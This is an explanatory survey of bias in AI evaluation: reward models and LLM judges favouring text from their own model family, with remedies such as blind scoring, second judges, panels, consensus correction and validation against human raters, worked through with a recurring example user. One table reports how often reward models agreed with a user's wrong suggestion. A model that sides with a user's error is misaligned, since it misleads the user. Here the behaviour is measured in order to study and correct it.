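Pooling many users would provide enough choices, but the average could hide family preference. A Llama judge that always favours the plan, which a Llama model wrote, would be right for Ben and wrong for Ana. If half the users were like Ben and half like Ana, the judge would be right 50% of the time, and the average wouldn't show that all its errors affected users like Ana.

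## Family preference in reward models

Most reward models belong to a model family, as LLM judges do, because developers rarely train one from scratch. They take an existing language model, known as the base model, replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on preferences. A researcher who switches from a GPT judge to a reward model to avoid a preference for GPT text may therefore still face family preference. The base model isn't always clear from the reward model's name. Skywork's second series, for example, includes versions built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and on Alibaba's Qwen3.

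Training data can also link a reward model to another model family. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many of their reward models on the Tulu preference mix, about 270,000 pairs of responses in which GPT-4o had picked the better one. A Llama-based reward model trained on those pairs may learn some of GPT-4o's preferences, so scoring with it instead of GPT-4o wouldn't necessarily remove those preferences from the scores.

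The evidence on reward models comes from general chat, questions with known answers and one-word replies, not from personalised responses.

### Ranking the base model's own text

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text from their base models. They collected responses to 977 chat prompts from eight language models and scored them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. They then ranked the eight responses to each prompt by reward and averaged the ranks, because rewards from different reward models aren't on the same scale.

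Malik and colleagues then compared how the three groups of reward models ranked the same responses, which removes the effect of the responses' average quality. Awuni and colleagues' comparison between judges does the same. Each group ranked text from its own base model higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues call this preference slight but statistically significant. They show its size only in charts of average ranks, which can't be converted into a win rate for comparison with the 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found for judges. The test also covers only three kinds of base model, and reward models with the same base aren't independent of one another.

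The Tulu result is the most informative because the Allen Institute for AI made Tulu 3 8B from the same pretrained model that Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tulu-based reward models still ranked Tulu's responses higher than Llama-based reward models did. The preference must therefore depend partly on post-training, and a Llama-based reward model may not favour all models derived from Llama equally.

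Malik and colleagues also separated the effects of the base model and the preference data, and found that both matter. They trained some reward models on the Tulu mix and others on the Skywork mix, which has about 80,000 pairs. Those trained on the Tulu mix favoured Tulu's responses more, probably because that mix includes responses written by a Tulu model. But reward models trained on the same mix still favoured their own base model's text, and 270,000 preference pairs weren't enough to remove the base model's influence.

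The base model matters even more when a reward model is used to train another language model. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a Tulu model that initially averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. Nine Tulu-based reward models raised this average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three Llama-based ones raised it to only 54.5 to 56.4, although all three had scored higher on RewardBench 2, the accuracy test the paper is named after. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using a reward model from the same lineage as the model being trained. This is sensible for training, but the shared lineage makes the reward model a poor choice for evaluating the result, since it may favour the trained model's text.

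### Agency and communion

A reward model can also inherit preferences about content. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied two groups of words that psychologists use to describe what people value. Agency words concern a person's own goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships with others, such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

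Ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, scored agency and communion words as possible answers to 54 versions of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

The two groups differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. The difference is relative, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

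To find the source, Christian and colleagues measured how likely the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, were to give each word as an answer. They found the same pattern in both the pretrained versions and the versions later trained to follow instructions.

They then compared the two models across the whole vocabulary they share. Training with a reward makes high-reward words more likely, so a change in a word's probability can be used to work out the reward behind it. Christian and colleagues applied this idea to two separate models and calculated what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the word's score is

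½ · (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

If Llama gives a word a 40% chance and Gemma gives it 10%, the score is 0.25 · ln 4, or about 0.35. A word with chances of 0.004% and 0.001% has the same ratio but a score close to zero, so words that neither model is likely to use hardly count.

For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

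This could plausibly lead reward models to favour responses from their own model family. A Llama model is more likely than a Gemma model to write "Freedom", and a Llama-based reward model is more likely than a Gemma-based one to reward it. But Christian and colleagues scored words, not responses from different families, so their results don't show how much a Llama-based reward model would favour a full Llama response.

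The preference a reward model inherits from its base model could also affect Ana. Suppose two responses recommend the same songs, but one promises that she will master them in ten weeks and the other says how much her family will enjoy hearing them. A Llama-based reward model might favour the first and a Gemma-based one might favour the second, regardless of which Ana would prefer.

### How much preference training removes

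Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then levelled off without closing.

Training on more data helped mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, but this took roughly 100,000 pairs in tests with different-sized samples from another dataset. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned even more towards communion than Gemma, and its gap with Llama remained at the largest sample, 106,000 pairs. Some public reward models still showed a clear Llama–Gemma gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method deliberately preserves part of the base model's behaviour.

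An earlier study, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), seems to suggest otherwise. The researchers added short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of otherwise identical responses. They used seven base models, including Falcon 7B, Flan-T5 and three Llama models. When simply prompted to choose, each base model had its own pattern of preferences. For instance, Flan-T5 favoured "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", while Falcon did the opposite.

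After training on advice from Reddit forums, the reward models became much more alike. They consistently favoured "I am a woman." over "I am a man.", and tended to favour "I am black." over the other statements about race. On preference data from Anthropic, which had machine-written responses, they favoured no statement. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from the training data.

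The models were biased in the same direction, but to different degrees. Kumar and colleagues measured how far the choice between two identical responses shifted from an even split, up to a maximum of 0.5. On the legal advice forum, the average shift for the gender statements ranged from 0.364 for Falcon to 0.479 for Flan-T5.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison because three of its five reward models used the same Skywork recipe on different base models. A fourth, from Malik and colleagues, has the same Llama base as one of the three. The table shows how often each model chose a correct maths answer over an incorrect one, first when the correct answer was concise and then when it was padded. The last column shows how often each agreed with a user's wrong suggestion on questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

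| Recipe | Base model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | Agreed with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 30.8% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.7% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43.1% |
| Malik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58.3% |

All four reward models penalised padding, but changing the training recipe made more difference than changing the model family. The penalty was 7.5 and 13.9 points for the two 8B Skywork models, and 25 points for the other Llama-based model. The two Llama-based models also differed by 27.5 points in how often they agreed with a wrong user, while the two 8B Skywork models differed by 7.1 points.

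Fein and colleagues also tested whether rewards depend on a response's style. They measured how predictable each of 4,800 responses was to each of ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The average size of the correlation across the ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12 for every reward model, though some individual correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4.

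These averages ignore whether a correlation is positive or negative, so a reward model that penalised its own family's style could have the same average as one that rewarded it. The fifth reward model averaged 0.10, although it is built on DeBERTa, which belongs to none of the three families. A reward model can therefore be sensitive to a family's style without being built on a model from that family, perhaps because of its training data.

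These findings can be reconciled if preference training overrides the base model's preferences on matters the data clearly address and leaves them largely intact elsewhere. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because only around 10,000 pairs from each Reddit forum were enough to give very different base models similar preferences. Votes on Reddit answers probably give strong evidence of whether readers like a personal opening, but few preference pairs bear on whether freedom is better than love. None of the four studies tests this explanation directly, but a researcher could add pairs that favour agency or communion words and check whether the gap closes sooner.

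If the explanation is right, the base model's influence is likely to persist in how a reward model scores matters of personal taste. Preference data contain plenty of evidence that people dislike wrong answers, but much less about what somebody like Ana wants from a piano lesson.

### A close comparison between two systems

Even a slight family preference in a reward model can decide which of two personalised systems appears better. Suppose a researcher builds one system on Llama and another on Qwen, has both answer questions from 1,000 users, and scores the responses with a Llama-based reward model. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

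Without a family preference, the reward model would score the Qwen system's response higher for 520 users and the Llama system's higher for 480. If a preference for the Llama family adds 0.2 to the reward of every Llama response, the winner changes only for users whose Qwen response was ahead by less than 0.2. If there are 50 such users, the Llama system wins by 530 to 470.

| Illustrative comparison | Qwen wins without the lean | Qwen wins with the lean | Does the overall winner change? |
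|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 520 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | Yes |
| Clear | 600 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 | No |

In the close comparison, 21 different verdicts would have been enough to change the result. The reward model's family preference matters even more if the researcher compares average rewards, because its full effect is then included in the averages. For example, a preference that adds 0.2 to Llama's rewards would change averages of 4.3 for Qwen and 4.2 for Llama to 4.3 and 4.4, putting Llama ahead.

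Testing more users wouldn't correct for a reward model's family preference. With 1,000 users, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a cautious researcher might treat 53% for Llama as inconclusive. With 100,000 users, the margin would shrink to about 0.3 points, and the wrong result would look certain. Rescoring the responses under another user's profile wouldn't reveal the preference either, because if it is the same under both profiles, it cancels out when the scores are compared.

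The lean would also mostly cancel if both systems used the same Llama model and differed only in how they personalised its responses, but preferences about content might remain. If one method made responses sound more ambitious and the other made them sound more sociable, a Llama-based reward model could still score the first higher for reasons unrelated to the users.

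## What happens when judges are changed, mixed or kept blind

Researchers change the scoring to correct a scorer's preference for its own model family, because testing more users doesn't correct it. They hide which model wrote each response, score everything again with a second judge, pool several judges' verdicts, or adjust the scores statistically. Three of the studies below used a second judge on personalised tasks. The evidence on the other remedies comes from general chat, factual questions and medical answers.

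### Hiding the author's name

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested directly whether it helps to hide the author. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen series, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in shuffled order and without names. The study measures the bias for each answer as

bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the author's own judge

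If the outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and its own judge ranks it third, the bias is 2 places. The answer's quality cancels out, as in Awuni and colleagues' comparison between judges.

The average bias was 1.22 places even though no judge could see a name. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Dropping the scoring rubric didn't reduce the bias, which was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions.

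On 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with the names of the models that wrote them attached. The bias was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them, so hiding the names made it slightly worse, if anything. Some judges may compensate when they can see that an answer is their own, but the study didn't test this. In Panickssery and colleagues' older experiment, by contrast, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes switched to whichever summary carried their name. Hiding names is easy and prevents that kind of error, but it doesn't control for self-preference.

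A judge with a modest bias on this measure may still be far from neutral. Claude Opus 5's bias was 0.97 places, a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it could have been at most 1.01, because outside judges gave its answers an average rank of about 2.01. Its own judge put them first almost every time. That may well have been correct, since the outside judges also ranked Opus 5 above every other model, but the study has no physicians' ratings yet to check this against.

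The result can also depend on whether judges rank or score. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places closer to first than outside judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower out of 5. Terra may score all answers strictly, and comparing only raw scores would make it look biased against itself.

Judges are probably responding to something in the text, such as its style or layout, so rewriting every response in a single style can reduce self-preference more than hiding names does. In *Beyond the Surface*, such rewriting more than halved the self-preference of two Llama models. But it could also remove what makes a personalised response better for a particular user, such as a short, informal style.

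### Scoring again with a second judge

More often, researchers who score personalised responses check their results by repeating the scoring with a judge from another developer. Litvak and Liu (2026) did this with 6,000 responses in *The Severance Problem*. Five models advised ten invented people in 30 situations, such as deciding whether to start training for a marathon. Each model answered under four conditions: with no information about the person, with a short summary of the person (a "memory"), with a list of what the model didn't know about the person, and with both the summary and the list. The list has six headings, including the person's body, history and responsibilities.

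GPT-5.2 scored every response, and then Claude Sonnet 4 scored them independently. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from the reported results. Personalisation (which Litvak and Liu call calibration) and usefulness are scored from 1 to 5. The last two columns give the share of responses that invented or contradicted a fact about the person.

| What the model received | Personalisation, GPT-5.2 | Personalisation, Sonnet 4 | Usefulness, GPT-5.2 | Usefulness, Sonnet 4 | False details, GPT-5.2 | False details, Sonnet 4 |
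|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.10 | 1.92 | 3.18 | 2.49 | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| List of unknowns | 2.69 | 2.05 | 3.07 | 2.74 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Memory | 3.45 | 3.47 | 3.64 | 3.63 | 6.5% | 16.1% |
| Memory and list | 3.55 | 3.51 | 3.44 | 3.62 | 2.7% | 10.2% |

Litvak and Liu conclude that both judges rank the four conditions in the same order. This is true for personalisation and false details, but the size of the effects differs a lot. Without a memory, the list raised personalisation by 0.58 points in GPT-5.2's scores and by only 0.13 in Sonnet 4's. The list alone also slightly lowered GPT-5.2's scores for usefulness but raised Sonnet 4's.

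Sonnet 4 was also one of the five models giving advice, which allows a rough check for self-preference. As a judge, it gave lower personalisation scores than GPT-5.2 did, by 0.29 points for its own responses and 0.19 for the other models' responses. Its usefulness scores were about 0.2 points lower for both. These scores show no sign that Sonnet 4 favoured its own responses, although a comparison with a single outside judge can't rule it out.

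Agreement is much higher when judges check definite facts. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents 130 incomplete requests on a simulated phone, such as to book the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. For that request, an agent has to look up the restaurant in the user's history and ask about the time and the number of guests. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the agents had met each criterion. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged all the same attempts and agreed with Claude on 95.9% of the criteria (Cohen's kappa 0.91). Agreement was equally high on the personalisation criteria.

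Even so, the second judge, Gemini, could change the order of closely matched agents. The two judges disagreed about the overall success of 3.6% of attempts, or roughly five per agent. Sonnet 5, which ranked second when it was the judge, had completed only four more tasks than the two agents behind it. Claude Opus 5 was 11 tasks ahead of Sonnet 5, so its first place is safer. Both judges were also among the seven agents, and Ning and colleagues report how often the judges agreed but not how the agents ranked under Gemini.

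Judges agree less when the criterion is taste. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people informally test models on their own kind of work, and automated this for programming. They described four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite standard problems as each user might put them. Judges then compared two models' responses from that user's point of view, on qualities such as clarity and tone. On these personalised prompts, pairs of judges agreed on 77% of verdicts, but Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among several raters, was only 0.34. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement, because one model often won most of the comparisons.

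Itzhak and colleagues also recalculated the results after excluding any judge that was also one of the two models being compared. This left only one of the three judges, Qwen3 14B, for the comparison of GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won on the personalised prompts.

| Simulated user | All three judges | Qwen3 14B only |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 77% | 72% |
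| Intermediate | 55% | 53% |
| AI researcher | 43% | 20% |
| Advanced developer | 58% | 40% |

For the advanced developer, the choice of judges changes which model wins. Itzhak and colleagues treat this as limited sensitivity to that choice, but a researcher choosing a model for that user would now pick the other model.

On the personalised prompts, removing these judges also lowered GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-4o for all four users, by 1 to 7 points. On the original prompts, removing them raised GPT-5.1's win rate in four of the eight comparisons and lowered it in the other four. The drop was therefore consistent only on the personalised prompts, which GPT-5.1 had rewritten. Self-preference is one possible reason. Another is that the remaining judges were smaller models and may have been worse at following long, detailed requests.

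### Errors that both judges share

When a second judge does confirm a ranking, both judges could still be wrong in the same way. Suppose that the lead a judge gives one system over another is the sum of three parts:

measured lead = true lead + shared error + that judge's own error

Comparing two judges can reveal only the errors that differ between them, because subtracting one judge's measured lead from the other's cancels both the true lead and any error they share. For example, if both judges add half a point to the longer response, the comparison won't show that extra half point.

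Length is a plausible example in the medical study. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a 1.31-place improvement in its average rank. Some of that improvement may be deserved, because longer answers can contain more useful detail. But if the judges overrate length, comparing own and outside judges would largely fail to reveal it, because both would share the bias.

Shared errors can also come from the prompt. In Litvak and Liu's study, both judges received the person's full profile and a list of facts that a good response should use or ask about. Litvak and Liu grouped those facts under the same six headings as the list of unknowns, so a model that has the list of unknowns is more likely to ask about what the judges are looking for. They didn't tell the judges which condition each response came from, but this can't remove the advantage, and neither can using a judge from another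 developer. They could test for it by having someone who hasn't seen the six headings write the judges' list of facts.

For the same reason, high agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy. On a few personalised items in Itzhak and colleagues' study, the three judges always agreed, while human raters agreed only 40% of the time. However, the researchers had selected items on which judges tended to agree.

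### Panels and how many votes they contain

A panel pools the verdicts of several judges, usually by averaging or majority vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) tested a panel of three smaller models from different developers. On question answering and general chat, the panel agreed with human judgments more closely than a single large judge did, at about a seventh of the cost.

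Mixing model families dilutes each judge's preference for its own. In the medical study's panel of eight, a model's own judge supplies one-eighth of its average rank, so GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of 2.94 places improved its average by about 0.37 places. That was still enough to put Sol ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, with average ranks of 4.30 and 4.39. Without each model's own vote, the averages become roughly 4.67 and 4.47, and Sonnet 5 moves ahead. Leaving out a model's own vote is easy, but it doesn't remove votes from related models. In Awuni and colleagues' study, having a single related judge on the panel coincided with a different outcome in 18.5% of cases.

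Panels also reduce random error, but by less than the number of judges suggests. Suppose there are n judges, the error in each judge's score has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The variance of the panel's average is then

(1/n²) · [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

An average of m fully independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective number of votes:

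m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are unrelated, 5 if the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.1, and 2.6 if it is 0.3. Kohli (2026) found that nine judges can carry only about two independent votes, which by this formula corresponds to an r of 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would equal no more than 1/r, or about 2.3, independent votes.

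The correlation, r, has to be between the judges' errors, not their verdicts, because two perfect judges would always agree and that would be no reason to count them as one. Measuring errors requires knowing which verdicts are right. Pombal and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha for shared mistakes of 0.31 on instructions and 0.15 on code. If alpha is a fair substitute for r, their five largest judges were worth roughly 2.2 independent votes on instructions and 3.1 on code.

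For personalised responses, the correlation could be much higher when important information about the user is missing. If Ana's profile doesn't mention the wedding, every judge has to guess how much time she has, and most will probably assume that an adult beginner can spend a year on the plan. Adding judges from other families wouldn't help much, because they don't have the missing fact either. The formula also describes only how much errors vary. If the whole panel leans towards structured courses, adding more judges with the same lean won't remove it from the average.

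### Correcting scores towards the consensus

A researcher can estimate each judge's bias and subtract it instead of averaging the judges. The simplest version subtracts γ, which Awuni and colleagues calculated as each judge's extra support for a family. This sets each judge's support for each family to the panel's average, so the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's responses would fall from 0.620 to 0.563.

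The correction is right if the panel's average is right. If Qwen's judge had scored a response higher for a real strength that the other judges' scores didn't reflect, the correction would remove that difference too.

*UDA* (2025) applies a more flexible correction to general chat. It starts from Elo ratings, used in chess, in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. A small neural network adjusts how many points are transferred and each model's estimated chance of winning. The network is trained to bring the judges' ratings closer together, without using human labels.

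The method reduced the spread between judges' ratings by up to 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human judgments by 24.7%. The smaller spread mainly shows that the training worked, since that was its goal. The higher correlation is better evidence of accuracy, and suggests that in general chat the judges' individual errors were often larger than the errors they shared. But moving the judges' ratings toward a consensus can't remove a shared error, because the consensus already contains it.

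Consensus is a much less suitable standard when users want different things. Suppose 70 of 100 people who ask about the piano want the plan and 30 want the songs. A panel that relies on general standards picks the plan for everyone, while one judge makes good use of the profiles and is right about 80% of each group. A correction that pulled this judge all the way to the consensus would have these effects:

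| Users | Judge's accuracy before correction | Judge's accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 70 who want the plan | 80% | 100% |
| 30 who want the songs | 80% | 0% |
| All 100 | 80% | 70% |

Overall accuracy would drop by 10 points, and people like Ana would bear all of the harm. The change would still look like a success because disagreement between the judges would fall to zero.

Consensus among judges is easier to defend for questions that have the same answer whoever is asking. Whether a piece can be played on a small keyboard doesn't depend on Ana's taste, so a judge that disagrees with all the others about it is probably wrong. But Ana may care more or less about the keyboard than about the ten-week deadline, so a researcher could let a panel decide whether a response meets each item in her rubric and ask her how much weight to give each one.

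## Checking scores against human raters

Comparing judges with one another can't reveal an error they all share, so researchers also need to compare scores with human judgments. That check can mislead too, for instance if the raters don't know what the user wants or the sampled pairs are much easier than those the scorer will be used on.

### A procedure for validating a scorer

These steps apply to reward models as well as LLM judges.

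1. Decide whose judgment counts. Only Ana can say which response suits Ana. Outside raters can check whether a response is accurate or meets a stated need, but they are a poor substitute for her on taste. On Dong and colleagues' poll questions, GPT-4 and outside raters both guessed people's answers correctly only a little over 60% of the time.

2. Sample close pairs as well as easy ones. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of easy pairs and 65% of close ones. If 80 of 100 sampled pairs are easy, its accuracy is 91%, but it would be only 65% in a comparison of two systems that produce nothing but close pairs. Researchers should report the two kinds separately. They also shouldn't use the scorer's own verdicts to decide which pairs are close, because that can lower its measured accuracy, as the filter in PersonalRewardBench probably did for Llama 3.3 70B.

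3. Hide which model wrote each response, from the human raters as well as the judge. This includes removing sentences in which a chatbot names its developer.

4. Randomise the order of the responses for the human raters, and show the judge each pair in both orders.

5. Measure how well humans agree. If outside raters supply the labels, at least two of them should rate the same pairs. If users supply their own labels, researchers can show them some pairs again later. For example, if Ana picks the response she likes less 10% of the time by accident, her repeated choices will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Even a perfect scorer would then match only 90% of her recorded choices.

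6. Compare the scorer with the humans on the same pairs, using a measure that corrects for chance as well as raw agreement.

7. Report the results by candidate family, meaning the family of the model that wrote each response. If a Llama judge agrees with users on 85% of the pairs where they preferred the Llama response and 75% of those where they preferred the Qwen response, an overall figure of 80% hides the difference. Each family should win a similar number of pairs in the sample. Otherwise noisy labels alone can produce a gap, as they could in Wataoka and colleagues' results for GPT-4.

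### One table, two very different kappas

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree. Pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. The probability of chance agreement on a category is the product of the two raters' shares for it, and Pₑ is the sum of these products.

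Ma and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B as the judge in their tests of best-of-N sampling and PPO. They compared its scores with human ratings on all 2,830 pairs in Personalized RewardBench. The model and the human raters both scored how well each response met the user rubric, and the table shows which response in each pair they scored higher.

| | Human: chosen response | Human: tie | Human: rejected response | Total |
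|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: chosen response | 2,757 | 2 | 0 | 2,759 |
| Judge: tie | 61 | 1 | 0 | 62 |
| Judge: rejected response | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 2,827 | 3 | 0 | 2,830 |

They agreed on 2,758 pairs (97.5%). Ma and colleagues report this agreement but not kappa, so the kappas below are calculated from their table.

With the categories as they stand, chance agreement is

Pₑ = (2,759 · 2,827 + 62 · 3 + 9 · 0) / 2,830² = 0.9739

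and kappa is (0.9746 − 0.9739) / (1 − 0.9739), or about 0.03. That is barely better than chance.

Now suppose a coin toss decides which response in each pair is A and which is B. The verdicts don't change, but the humans now prefer A about 1,413.5 times and B equally often, while the judge picks each about 1,384 times. Chance agreement falls to

Pₑ = (2 · 1,384 · 1,413.5 + 62 · 3) / 2,830² = 0.4886

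and kappa rises to (0.9746 − 0.4886) / (1 − 0.4886), or about 0.95.

The first kappa is low because both raters nearly always favour the chosen response. A scorer that always answered "chosen" would agree with the humans on 99.9% of pairs, compared with 97.5% for the judge, but it would need to know in advance which response was the chosen one, and the judge's task is to work that out. The A/B version therefore describes the judge's performance better. Because the choice of categories can change kappa this much, the table behind it should be printed too.

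Even a kappa of 0.95 is weak evidence here, because the pairs were built to differ sharply. The five annotators also divided the pairs among themselves, so the study has no measure of agreement between humans to compare with the judge's.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the humans' ratings for meeting the rubric averaged 0.97 for the chosen responses and 0.12 for the rejected ones. The judge's ratings averaged 0.86 and 0.39, a gap little more than half as wide. Measuring only how often the judge and the humans agree on the better response wouldn't reveal this difference. It matters because Ma and colleagues then used the judge to score single responses. Those responses came from a small Qwen model, whereas Gemini had written all the responses in the human check. A Qwen judge's preference for Qwen text would mostly cancel out when they compared reward models, since the same Qwen model wrote the responses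 each time, but not in a comparison with another model family.

### What "human-level" means

Human raters also disagree, so researchers often compare a judge's agreement with them to their agreement with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) did this for 54 judges. Three experts and each judge scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing each with a reference answer. The average kappa between experts was 0.80.

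Judges first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 did. But correlation only measures whether scores rise and fall together. In an example that Han and colleagues give, a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of only 0.45. They therefore also calculated

z = (judge's average kappa with the experts − experts' average kappa with one another) / standard deviation of the experts' kappas

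A judge counted as human-like if its z was between −1 and 1. Twenty-three judges met this criterion, and another four had a z above 1, meaning they agreed with the experts more than the experts typically agreed with each other. Three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is a rough estimate, and a judge near the cut-off could easily fall on either side.

Mixtral 8x22B had the highest z, 1.45, and had also written some of the answers. Favouring its own answers would normally have lowered its agreement with the experts, so its high z isn't a sign of bias. But an overall kappa doesn't measure whether the judge was equally accurate on answers from every source.

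The experts also had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before they could continue. This rule makes sense when there is a reference answer, but in a study of taste it would exclude people for having unusual preferences.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out each rater in turn and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters, counting ties for both. The judge beats the rater if the share of items on which it does better or ties is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin, which allows for the judge being cheaper. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for the number of tests.

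Suppose the judge does better on 18 of 100 items, the rater does better on 22, and they tie on 60. The judge is at least as good on 78 items and the rater on 82. Calderon and colleagues subtract 20 points from the rater's score if the rater is an expert, because experts are expensive, and 10 points if the rater is a crowd worker. The judge would then beat an expert (78 against 62) but not a crowd worker, because 78 against 72 isn't a significant difference with 100 items. Passing the test therefore doesn't mean that the judge is as accurate as the people it replaces.

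Without examples in their prompts, none of the six models tested passed on a sample from MT-Bench, the source of the 85% agreement figure that made LLM judges popular. GPT-4o was at least as good as the left-out expert on 77% of items, but it didn't beat any of the three experts. The sample averaged only about two experts per item, so the model and the left-out expert were often compared against just one other expert's opinion.

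The test has a more basic problem with personal taste. Calderon and colleagues prove that when raters choose between categories such as A and B, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score. If Ana is one of three raters and the other two prefer the plan, that judge picks the plan. They also propose variants for comparing a judge with a single expert and for respecting minority opinions.

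*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for data in which different people rate different items. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, disagreement is 0.72, so agreement may fall by 0.072, to about 0.21. Across 20 datasets, most unrelated to chatbot responses, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases.

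Because the margin grows with human disagreement, a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below about 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their preference datasets are well below this, with agreement of 0.12 for generated images, 0.04 for video and 0.01 for speech. Agreement was 0.28 on MultiPref, which compares text responses. Low agreement can mean that raters were careless, but it can also mean that they wanted different things, which is when personalisation is most useful.

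Omar and colleagues simulated raters from two groups with different views. A judge that follows the larger group usually passes, while one that follows the smaller group rarely does if the larger group dominates. They suggest testing each group separately, with at least three ratings per item from each. This works for groups but not for one person like Ana, who can't give three independent ratings of the same item.

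### Why agreement on stated criteria says little about taste

Two studies of personalisation report that LLM judges and people agreed more than 95% of the time. Litvak and Liu report that human raters agreed with GPT-5.2 in 194 of 200 cases (97%). Ning and colleagues had people check Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on 100 attempts at phone tasks. The raters agreed with Claude on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89), and on whether the whole task had succeeded in 97.0% of cases (kappa 0.94).

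| | Litvak and Liu | Ning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people checked | 50 pairs of responses | 100 attempts at phone tasks |
| Question | Which response is more personalised, and which mentions more unknown facts? | Did the attempt meet each preset criterion? |
| Agreement with the judge | 97% | 95.7% by criterion (kappa 0.89) |
| The user | One of ten invented people | One invented person |

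Litvak and Liu's 200 cases come from two raters each judging the same 50 pairs on two questions. On personalisation, one rater agreed with GPT-5.2 on all 50 pairs and the other on 47, so the raters agreed with each other on 47. Litvak and Liu randomised the order of the responses, which is good practice, but the result also depends on how far apart GPT-5.2's scores were. If one response mentioned six unknown facts and the other mentioned two, nearly anyone would pick the same one.

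The raters also didn't check the false details that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 had counted very differently. A human check would have been more useful on those details than on a question where the two judges already agreed about the ranking.

Ning and colleagues' task suits an LLM judge better because the correct values are known in advance. If the user wants a table for four at 7:30, a person and a judge can both see whether the agent booked one. The kappa of 0.89 is good evidence that Claude Sonnet 5 checks such facts reliably.

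Neither study tests personal taste, because the invented people in them have only the preferences that the researchers wrote down. If a real user's rubric leaves out something the user cares about, a judge and a human rater who both follow it can agree perfectly and still be wrong about what the user prefers.

Some illustrative numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the response that better meets the rubric is the one the user prefers in 70% of pairs, and the judge applies the rubric correctly in 97%. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the judge matches the user in

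0.97 · 0.70 + 0.03 · 0.30 = 0.688

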